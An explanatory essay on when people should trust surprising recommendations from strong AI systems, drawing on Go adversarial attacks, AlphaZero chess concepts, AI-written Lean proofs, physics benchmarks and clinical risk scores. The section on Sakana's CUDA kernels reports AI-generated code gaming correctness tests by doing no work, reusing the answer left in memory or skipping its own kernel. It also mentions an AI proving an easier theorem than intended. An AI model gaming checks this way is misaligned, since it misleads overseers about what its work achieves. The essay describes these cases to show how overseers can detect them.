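KataGo's developers had already tried the first. In December 2022 they began starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions containing the trap. KataGo became very good at beating the original attacker, but new attackers won with rings of different shapes. One found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back.

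For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the attacker and training the attacker to beat KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, which might fail on large rings.

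| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from trap positions (December 2023 network) | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from trap positions (May 2024 network) | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defender | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
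| Same defender and attacker | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect. One attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But another attacker still won 42% at 65,536 visits, and training it took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender.

The first two defences seem to have taught KataGo to handle particular rings but not rings in general. Changing the ring's size or the stones inside it makes little difference to a human but was enough to fool the program again. The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks aren't the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. A copy that misjudges rings in the same way will rarely exploit them, so neither side has much chance to learn. This explanation is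 plausible but unproven, as they didn't test a strong program trained in another way. They also didn't test any KataGo network newer than May 2024, so later ones may resist these attacks better.

### What strength, confidence and search reveal about one move

AlphaGo's overall strength was a good reason to trust its ordinary moves. It made about 100 moves per game, so one serious mistake every five games would be one in about 500 moves. But a strange move is more likely than an ordinary one to be a mistake. If five moves per game startled professionals, which is a guess, and every serious mistake was among them, then one startling move in 25 would be a serious mistake, 20 times the rate for all moves. Deferring to AlphaGo on a startling move would still avoid a serious mistake 96% of the time, which is good enough for a board game but might not be for surgery.

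These odds and the program's stated confidence are reliable only if nobody is choosing positions to make it fail. Suppose that when KataGo puts its chance of winning at 99%, it wins 99% of ordinary games but only 3% of games against the cyclic attacker. If one in 1,000 of these games involves the attack, KataGo will win 98.9% overall. If half do, it will win 51%. KataGo displays 99% in both cases, so the overseer needs to know who the opponent is.

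Confidence is also a weak check on a strange move because the value network that produces the estimate helps choose the move. If the network misjudges a position, it can cause both a bad move and a high estimate. A sudden drop in the estimate is more informative. AlphaGo's estimate fell at move 87 because it was in trouble, and KataGo's estimates sometimes swung wildly before it lost. An overseer should take such a drop seriously, though it may come too late to save the game.

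Deeper search is a better check when the program merely stopped searching too soon, as Deep Blue did when it missed Kasparov's draw. It helps much less when the network misjudges the positions that the search reaches. As a rough guide, increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to ten million reduced the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%, so about three-quarters of the losses remained. If three-quarters of faulty moves and all sound moves likewise survived a deeper search, survival would raise the probability that a move was sound from 50% to only 57%. If the deeper search produces a different move, however, the overseer has learned something useful.

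The kind of judgement a move depends on also matters. Wu says that modern Go programs are far better than humans at weighing small, long-term advantages. They are weaker at long sequences where the outcome depends on one exact reply, and professionals still occasionally out-calculate them there. Move 37 depended on weighing long-term advantages, while the reply to move 78 required exact calculation.

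People objected to move 37 because strong players didn't normally play there, but no one showed how Lee could punish it. With move 79, they could point to a specific better reply and play out what followed. The same is possible with the cyclic attack, where even an amateur can see that a ring is running out of empty points and show how to save it. An overseer who is much weaker than the program should usually defer when they can only say that a move looks wrong, but should stop and check when they can show how it loses.

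## Teaching AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas to grandmasters

When a strong program plays a strange move and nobody can show what is wrong with it, an overseer can ask whether there is an idea behind it. A real idea should apply to more than one position, so someone who studies a few examples should get better at finding good moves in new positions. Deep Blue's random rook move would fail this test because there was no idea behind it to learn.

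Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried the test on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. They searched its neural network for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They had some reason to expect that people could understand these ideas, because McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many familiar chess concepts in the network.

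### Finding the ideas

Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, enough to score about 61% against the other. The stronger version's different choices probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, AlphaZero's search, like AlphaGo's, produces one line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. The network represents every position along these lines as a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues looked for another list of the same length, v, that satisfies

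v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t steps into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the list t steps into a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. So v measures something that is never lower in the chosen line than in the rejected one. Reversing the inequality finds things that the program avoids. Many lists satisfy the condition, and Schut and colleagues took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. They call this list a concept, and its examples are other positions where the same v separates the chosen line from the rejected ones.

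A concept found this way may already be familiar to every chess player, or may fit only the position it came from, so most of the work was filtering out candidates. Schut and colleagues first tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained this student to copy the final version's choices in some of the examples and tested it on the rest. A student trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

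The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each v from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer fit, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters. This filter defines novelty statistically, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept that passes may still be closely related to ideas players already have.

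### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that count seems to include the repeats, so probably only about two-thirds were distinct.

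According to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A player who found the right move for the wrong reasons got no credit.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White chose 9.Be3, which brings a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5, putting the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. White loses no time, though it looks that way, because Black has also used a move. The resulting position is the one the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

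That difference matters a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks White's queen and White gives it up for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count is nine points of material for six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better after the sacrifice, but with the pawn on h7 the sacrifice loses. The blog post gives the same assessment of the two positions and adds that the pawn on h6 also weakens Black's plan to advance another pawn to f5.

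The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. All four players did better overall:

| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The fourth player's reported gain is 6 percentage points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16, or 44%. That player solved only one more puzzle than before.

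Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one failure, a player found AlphaZero's move g4 before the lesson but missed its move 18.a4 in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that overthinking may have caused the miss. A player who has just seen a series of surprising solutions could easily reject a good move for being too obvious. But each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so a drop could also mean that the second set was harder.

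### Did they learn the ideas?

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. The gain is large, but the evidence that it wasn't luck is modest. If teaching had no effect, and each of the ten concepts whose score changed was equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would go up about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. They describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

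Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the concepts. In the second phase, the players saw that AlphaZero often didn't choose the natural move. Someone who learned only that could do better on the new puzzles by looking harder at strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it, since they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is plausible, though it fits poorly with overthinking as an explanation for the failures.

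The study would have been more informative with a control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles for unrelated concepts and then took the same final test. If this group had improved just as much, the specific concepts would have contributed nothing. Schut and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the student networks, with mixed results. Students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions. But those examples also improved their ability to match AlphaZero in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of the benefit seems to have come from better practice material. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with similar human controls, in which some learners saw the recommended moves with no explanation and others got an explanation with no useful content.

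The blogger has a different doubt, that the grandmasters may have known the ideas all along. Strong players know about provoking a weak pawn move, and may have considered 9.Bg5 but missed the queen sacrifice that justifies it. On this view, AlphaZero's advantage in that puzzle was calculation, and a lesson would help mainly by showing the players where to calculate. It is also hard to say what the idea is. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and, later, a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common.

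Schut and colleagues also drew the new puzzles from the same pool as the old ones and assigned them to phases at random, so the study tested transfer to new positions but not to new kinds of position. Chess programs can be poor at new kinds of position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching. They note that it has a rating of 2750 in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares. An idea that still helped people in Chess960 would be less likely to depend on the details of familiar positions.

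### Bad habits can be taught too

If the grandmasters did learn what AlphaZero was doing, that would show that its moves followed a pattern, but a program's mistakes can also follow a pattern.

KataGo's failure to recognize endangered rings of stones would probably pass both of the filters used on AlphaZero. The failure doesn't appear in human games, because people see the danger. A student network trained to copy KataGo's moves would also learn to ignore the rings, and would then agree with KataGo more often in new positions. Starting from moves favored by a stronger version of a program but not by a weaker one gives some protection, since most such changes are presumably improvements, but a program can get worse at something even as it becomes stronger overall.

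People also learn errors from machines. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. Some participants had help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample, with 40% dark cells and 60% light. In the second experiment, the assisted group misjudged 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the AI was removed, the previously assisted group still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the unassisted group.

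People also repeated the error on samples the AI had never labelled. When the cells were split exactly evenly, people who had worked with the AI chose the answer that matched its mistake on an average of 2.91 of five samples, compared with 2.15 for those who had not. By the standard of the grandmaster study, they had learned a concept and applied it to new cases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect in people judging whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad.

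Grandmasters know far more about chess than these participants knew about an invented disease, so they should be harder to mislead. But the participants had a simple rule to follow and could see the cells for themselves. In a third experiment, 81% of them noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet the bias persisted. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings about possible errors made people less likely to acquire the bias, though people with AI help still made more errors than people without it.

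Teachability is good evidence against a random error but weak evidence against a consistent flaw. Suppose an overseer thinks a strange recommendation has a 50% chance of being sound, a 25% chance of coming from a consistent flaw and a 25% chance of being a random error. Suppose people can learn 60% of sound ideas and 60% of consistent flaws, but find a pattern in only 5% of random errors. If the recommendation is teachable, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 65%. Nearly all the remaining risk is that it comes from a consistent flaw, and more teaching won't reduce that risk.

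Failure to teach an idea is also only weak evidence that the idea is wrong. Four of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lesson. If AlphaZero's moves were right, an overseer who trusted only what they could learn would have rejected many good moves.

### Checking whether the moves were good

The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they agreed with AlphaZero's. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) similarly proposes scoring people by whether they can predict how a machine would classify new examples. This is a sensible measure of how well someone understands the machine, but it can't show whether the machine is right. Schut and colleagues checked the quality of their puzzles by having AlphaZero play against itself, so any error in its evaluations could affect both the solution and the check.

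A second engine would be a more independent check, depending on how its developers built it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) compared KataGo's estimates of who would control each part of the board with Leela Zero's, to check that they weren't measuring one engine's quirks. But both programs learned mainly by self-play, and Leela Zero had repeated AlphaGo's losing reply to Lee Sedol's move 78. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, would be a weak check on AlphaZero for the same reason. An engine that learned in another way would be better. It could play many games from each puzzle position, half starting with AlphaZero's move and half with the grandmaster's, to see which move wins more often.

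Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) used both an objective score and a control group in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. Their 1,155 participants earned points by choosing routes through networks of links. The best strategy, which people rarely think of, was to accept losses early to reach much more valuable links later. A simple learning program found it after a few minutes of training. The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of players who learned from the generation before, and put three machine players in the first generation of 15 groups.

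In nine of those 15 groups, people in every later generation used the machine's strategy, and in the other six they used it for a while and then lost it. In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it. Every network was new, so players couldn't succeed by memorising routes, and they scored points for results whether or not they agreed with the machine. People therefore learned something from the machine that practice alone almost never taught them, and judging by the points, it was worth learning. The task was much simpler than chess, though, and had a clear best strategy that people could state in a sentence.

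Whether a chess move is good can also depend on who has to play the moves after it. One grandmaster called 58...g4, AlphaZero's solution to another puzzle, "practically" wrong, which in chess usually means that a move may be sound in theory but is a poor choice in a real game. AlphaZero can sacrifice its queen and then defend its advantage precisely for 30 moves, but a person who copies the sacrifice may not be able to. An overseer who has to carry out the rest of a plan without the system's help should test the recommendation under those conditions. In chess, that means having people as well as engines play on from the position.

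## Proofs, physics and code: surprises that could be checked

Chess engines can only estimate whether one of AlphaZero's sacrifices was right. Mathematicians, physicists and programmers can often do better, because they can check a proof step by step, redo a calculation or run a program. But every check leaves something out, and sometimes the check itself is wrong.

### A proof that hardly anyone could read

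In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. ETH concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and must find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Under ETH, there is a constant δ above zero such that no algorithm can solve every puzzle in fewer than 2^(δn) steps. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger, so most experts would have thought a refutation unlikely.

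According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both companies' papers give an algorithm with a running time of

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where O means "at most a constant times". The exponent is n multiplied by something that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For large enough n it therefore falls below δn, however small δ is.

Both companies also wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few permitted axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how odd it looks.

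Formal checking matters most when a proof is too strange for people to follow. OpenAI also released a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is computationally intractable. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), her husband reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof read like something written "by someone who's on psychedelics". The citations were often irrelevant, and the proof relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out that approach.

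These would be good reasons to stop reading a paper from an unknown author. Aaronson was still fairly sure the proof was right, because it had a Lean certificate, though apparently nobody understood the proof yet. An overseer who accepted only ideas that people could learn, as in the grandmaster study, would have rejected the proof.

Human referees can also miss errors for a long time. According to Novaknown, a serious mistake in Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure went unnoticed for 14 months until Harald Helfgott found it.

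### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but it doesn't check whether that is the theorem people wanted. If the file defined a computer that could multiply numbers of any length in one step, a valid proof could show an algorithm running much faster than it would on any real machine.

The ETH proofs had smaller mismatches. OpenAI's Lean proof established a running time of 2^O(n · (log log n)² / √log n), slightly slower than the one in its paper. This still refutes ETH, because the factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero, but the Lean proof didn't cover the paper's faster running time. Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers used a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent replicator, pointed out on the day of the announcement that the step between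 the two was informal. Eleven days later he reported computer checks that closed the gap, though some of the connecting steps were still in prose.

Someone also has to compare the formal statement with the paper. Anthropic left this to other instances of the AI models that wrote its Lean proof, and these would probably share any misreading. For OpenAI's proof, a person made the comparison. In the note *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, published the day after the announcement, Szeider (2026) found that the Lean file correctly states the intended result, for the weaker bound.

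Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the new algorithm saves any work. The version that attains the paper's bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Many practical scheduling problems can be written as 3-SAT puzzles, but even though the theorem is correct, it would be bad advice to tell a company to rewrite its scheduling software to use this algorithm, because the company would gain nothing.

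A month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof that ETH is false. Cook (2026) gives its length as 18 pages in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas were their own, although they used an OpenAI model extensively to explore and refine them. Their proof lets people check the conclusion without relying on a Lean file.

### How far one Lean proof reaches

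A Lean proof may cover only part of an announced result. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that every smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as a sphere can be matched to the ordinary sphere smoothly, without creases. A single exception, called an exotic sphere, refutes it, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists.

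OpenAI's six papers go further and say that there are infinitely many exotic spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof doesn't cover this. The Lean proof also takes a different route from the lead paper, so it settles the conjecture without checking that paper's argument. Some of the 372 results in OpenAI's earlier release had no Lean proof, and Fortnow's *OpenAI Math* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

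*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) scanned 327,902 lines of code and found no placeholders for missing steps and no added axioms. The final theorem is the negation of a statement adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. To confirm that this is the right theorem, a reader needs to check only that statement and the library definitions it uses. A bad definition elsewhere in the code could make the proof useless for other purposes, but it couldn't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

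Starting from a statement that other people have already written in a library also makes it harder for an AI to prove an easier theorem than the intended one without being noticed. An AI that writes both the theorem and its proof might do this by accident or design.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most physics calculations have no Lean proof, so physicists usually check them against someone else's answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research-level calculations from experts, with answers that weren't publicly available. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents and graded only the final answers.

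Formulas are awkward to grade because the same formula can be written in many ways, so the researchers asked for numbers that would be hard to guess. In one problem, experts had a formula for how often axions, hypothetical particles, turn into photons inside a solid. The agents had to calculate the rate for two specific axion masses.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but the researchers at first counted several of its correct answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The experts corrected these errors, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50, so it was right in all but one of its disagreements with the original answer key.

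The same rule would have worked badly for a weaker agent. GLM 5.3 failed 29 of the 50 problems with web access, even after the corrections. On one of those problems, GLM and Gemini 3.8 Flash took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and used them unchanged in four dimensions. An expert who read their work could have seen the mistake without knowing the answer.

Without web access, Astra also wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. It solved both when it could search the literature. If an agent says a question is flawed, the overseer can easily rerun the agent with better sources before asking an expert to look for the flaw.

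Sometimes the question was unclear. An automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to allow for the agents' choices. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it, and the intended solution partly depends on a play on the question's terms.

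Checking only the disagreements can't reveal errors that the expert and the agent share. The numbers here were so hard to guess that the two were very unlikely to agree by accident. But if both had relied on the same mistaken formula in a published paper, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check them. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would help. It is also better for the expert to redo the calculation without seeing the AI's answer, since an expert who knows the expected number may stop checking after reaching it.

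### Detectors tested in simulation

A new machine design can't be checked against an answer key, but it can be tested in simulation. Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser light that has travelled along different paths. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Adhikari and colleagues used a computer to search for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. Some of the layouts looked wrong to physicists at first, but in simulations they were more sensitive than the best human designs.

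This is good evidence that the designs would work if the simulator includes all the important physics and the parts perform as specified. It is weaker evidence that anyone could build them, because a real detector may have noise that the simulator omits, or need mirrors that nobody can make or align precisely enough. The evidence still comes from simulation rather than measurements from a working detector, and full-size detectors are kilometres long, so building one just to check a strange layout is not feasible.

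The search also makes simulator errors more dangerous. If an error makes a few bad designs look excellent, a search for the highest score will tend to find them, while a human designer searching less thoroughly might never come across the error. A strange layout with a very high score could therefore be a discovery or the result of such an error.

Physicists can check a surprising design before they build anything large. They can run it in a simulator written by another group, which is less likely to have the same bug as the original simulator. They can also remove the strange parts one at a time to see which produce the gain. If a single loop of mirrors produces most of it, they can try to derive the effect by hand and then test that loop on a laboratory bench.

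### Kernels that did no work

In February 2025 the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and an evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips (unrelated to Lean's kernel). Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that some of these kernels ran 10–100 times faster than their equivalents in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI.

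People who tried the system soon got very different results. One user found that it made training three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Another, main_horse, tested Sakana's kernels and found that the system had cheated. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces an update in which Sakana credited main_horse and said that some kernels had escaped the correctness check by exploiting the way the test code handled memory.

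Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can pass such a test by doing nothing. The test runs a trusted program to get the right answer and leaves that answer in the chip's memory. It then runs the new kernel, which receives the same memory for its output. If the kernel does nothing, the right answer is still there, and the test finds a perfect match. The kernel also looks extremely fast because it does no work.

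Filling the output memory with junk before each run would expose this trick, but Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab also found models that wrote a real kernel and never called it, or that passed the work to an existing library.

A few cheating kernels can make up most of the best results. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 kernels, of which 1% cheat and appear at least 50 times faster, while 0.1% of the others really are that fast. Then there are 100 cheating kernels and about 10 genuine successes, so about 91% of the most impressive results are fake. A company that publishes its best results would mostly be publishing fake speedups.

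Even without understanding a kernel's code, an overseer can check whether a claimed speedup is physically possible, because a chip can move only so much data per second. If the kernel has to read 4 gigabytes from memory and the chip can move 2,000 gigabytes per second, the kernel needs at least 2 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds would mean that it isn't reading all its data.

Another protection is to hide some of the tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied thousands of attempts by AI agents to speed up code, including graphics kernels. The researchers kept a set of real tasks hidden while the agents improved their code. If code gets better on the visible tests but not on the hidden tasks, the agent has probably learned to game the tests.

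### Cost and coverage

According to Thakker's *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (2026), formalizing a page of a textbook used to take 40 hours, while the whole Lean verification of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took 17 hours.

| Check | Main cost | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | Hours of computing, plus a person's time to read the statement | The theorem in the file is true | Whether it is the intended theorem, and whether it is useful |
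| Expert's answer | Up to about a day of an expert's time for a typical problem | The final number is right | The reasoning, and any errors the expert shares |
| Detector simulation | Computing time | The design works under the simulated physics | Missing physics, and whether anyone can build it |
| Automatic kernel test | A quick run on a chip | The output matches on the tested inputs | Whether the kernel did the work |

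Lean covers the most for the effort it takes, because people read a short statement instead of a proof that may be hundreds of thousands of lines long. The kernel test was also easy to run, but the programs being tested could access the memory that held the right answers. An overseer should ask whether the system being tested can see or change anything that the test relies on.

The meaning of a failed check also depends on the kind of check. If Lean rejects a proof, the proof has a gap or an error, but the theorem may still be true. If a strong agent disagrees with an expert's answer, the expert may be wrong, as Astra showed. When a check can fail for reasons unrelated to the recommendation's quality, rejecting everything that fails will discard some insights.

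Testing the check first, on something whose quality is already known, often takes little effort. Sakana could have submitted a kernel that did nothing and seen whether it passed. Physicists can simulate an existing detector and compare the result with its measured sensitivity. Two experts can test an answer key by separately solving a few of the problems before any AI sees them.

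## Faulty risk scores and the people who overrode them

A risk score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, such as a patient's death or a defendant's failure to appear in court, so nobody can check it the way Lean checks a proof. Acting on the score can also change the outcome. If doctors give a high-risk patient excellent care and the patient lives, the score may still have been right.

People who receive risk scores can usually override them, and the evidence on whether they should looks contradictory. Doctors explained why a dangerous pattern in pneumonia models was misleading, and workers at a child-abuse hotline often declined to follow scores that a software fault had distorted. But most judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

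### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that on one dataset a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each risk factor, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

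A less accurate model in the same project learned rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious risk factor. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They said hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately, and the extra care had saved many of them. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

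This is confounding, where the effect of one thing (asthma) gets mixed up with that of another (the care people with asthma receive). An invented example shows how confounding can reverse a pattern.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | intensive | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| With asthma | ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| With asthma | all | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
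| Without asthma | intensive | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Without asthma | ordinary | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Without asthma | all | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |

Asthma doubles the risk of death under either kind of care, but patients with asthma die less often overall because most of them get intensive care. If a hospital took their 5.6% death rate as a sign of low risk and gave all 1,000 of them ordinary care, 200 would die instead of 56.

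Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem. Those patients would have received the same kinds of care, so a model that had learned the asthma rule would predict their deaths better than one that hadn't. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues describe has 46 facts about each patient, including age, blood tests and X-ray findings, but nothing about the care that followed.

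### Why the researchers gave up the neural network

The neural network had almost certainly also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. The researchers could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. But they couldn't read the network, so they didn't know what other patterns needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

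Later methods reduced the downside of this choice. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues built a model that adds up the effects of each fact and of ten pairs of facts on risk, and shows each effect as a graph. On the second pneumonia dataset it scored 0.858, better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method that people can't easily read.

The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time the researchers could see similar patterns in the graphs. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they proposed investigating before editing the graphs. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who hadn't had a certain blood test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. That pattern could mislead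 a hospital that changed its rules on when to order the test.

A readable model helps only if the reader notices that something is wrong. People are likely to miss a false pattern that matches their expectations, and they may delete a real discovery because it looks odd. The doctors avoided the second mistake by working out how the asthma pattern could be true in the records and still be bad advice. The slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the unedited model as correct for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer needs to predict who will die under the usual care, whereas a doctor is deciding what care to give.

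### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The pneumonia researchers found the fault before any hospital relied on the model, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a faulty score was already in use. Workers at the county's child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports, based on the estimated risk that the child would be reported again or that the authorities would remove the child from home. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval.

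The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros instead of the real information, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct score for each report and compared reports that had similar displayed scores but different correct ones. If workers had followed only the displayed scores, they would have investigated these reports at the same rate.

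The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score of 11–15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged as mandatory and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

Workers were therefore much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they treated overestimated reports much like correctly scored ones. Even in that range, they followed most of the false flags. In an extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data with regressions and found a slight automation bias when closing a report needed a supervisor's approval.

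The workers had two sources of information that the fault didn't affect. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that newer workers, who had always had a score, might not do as well.

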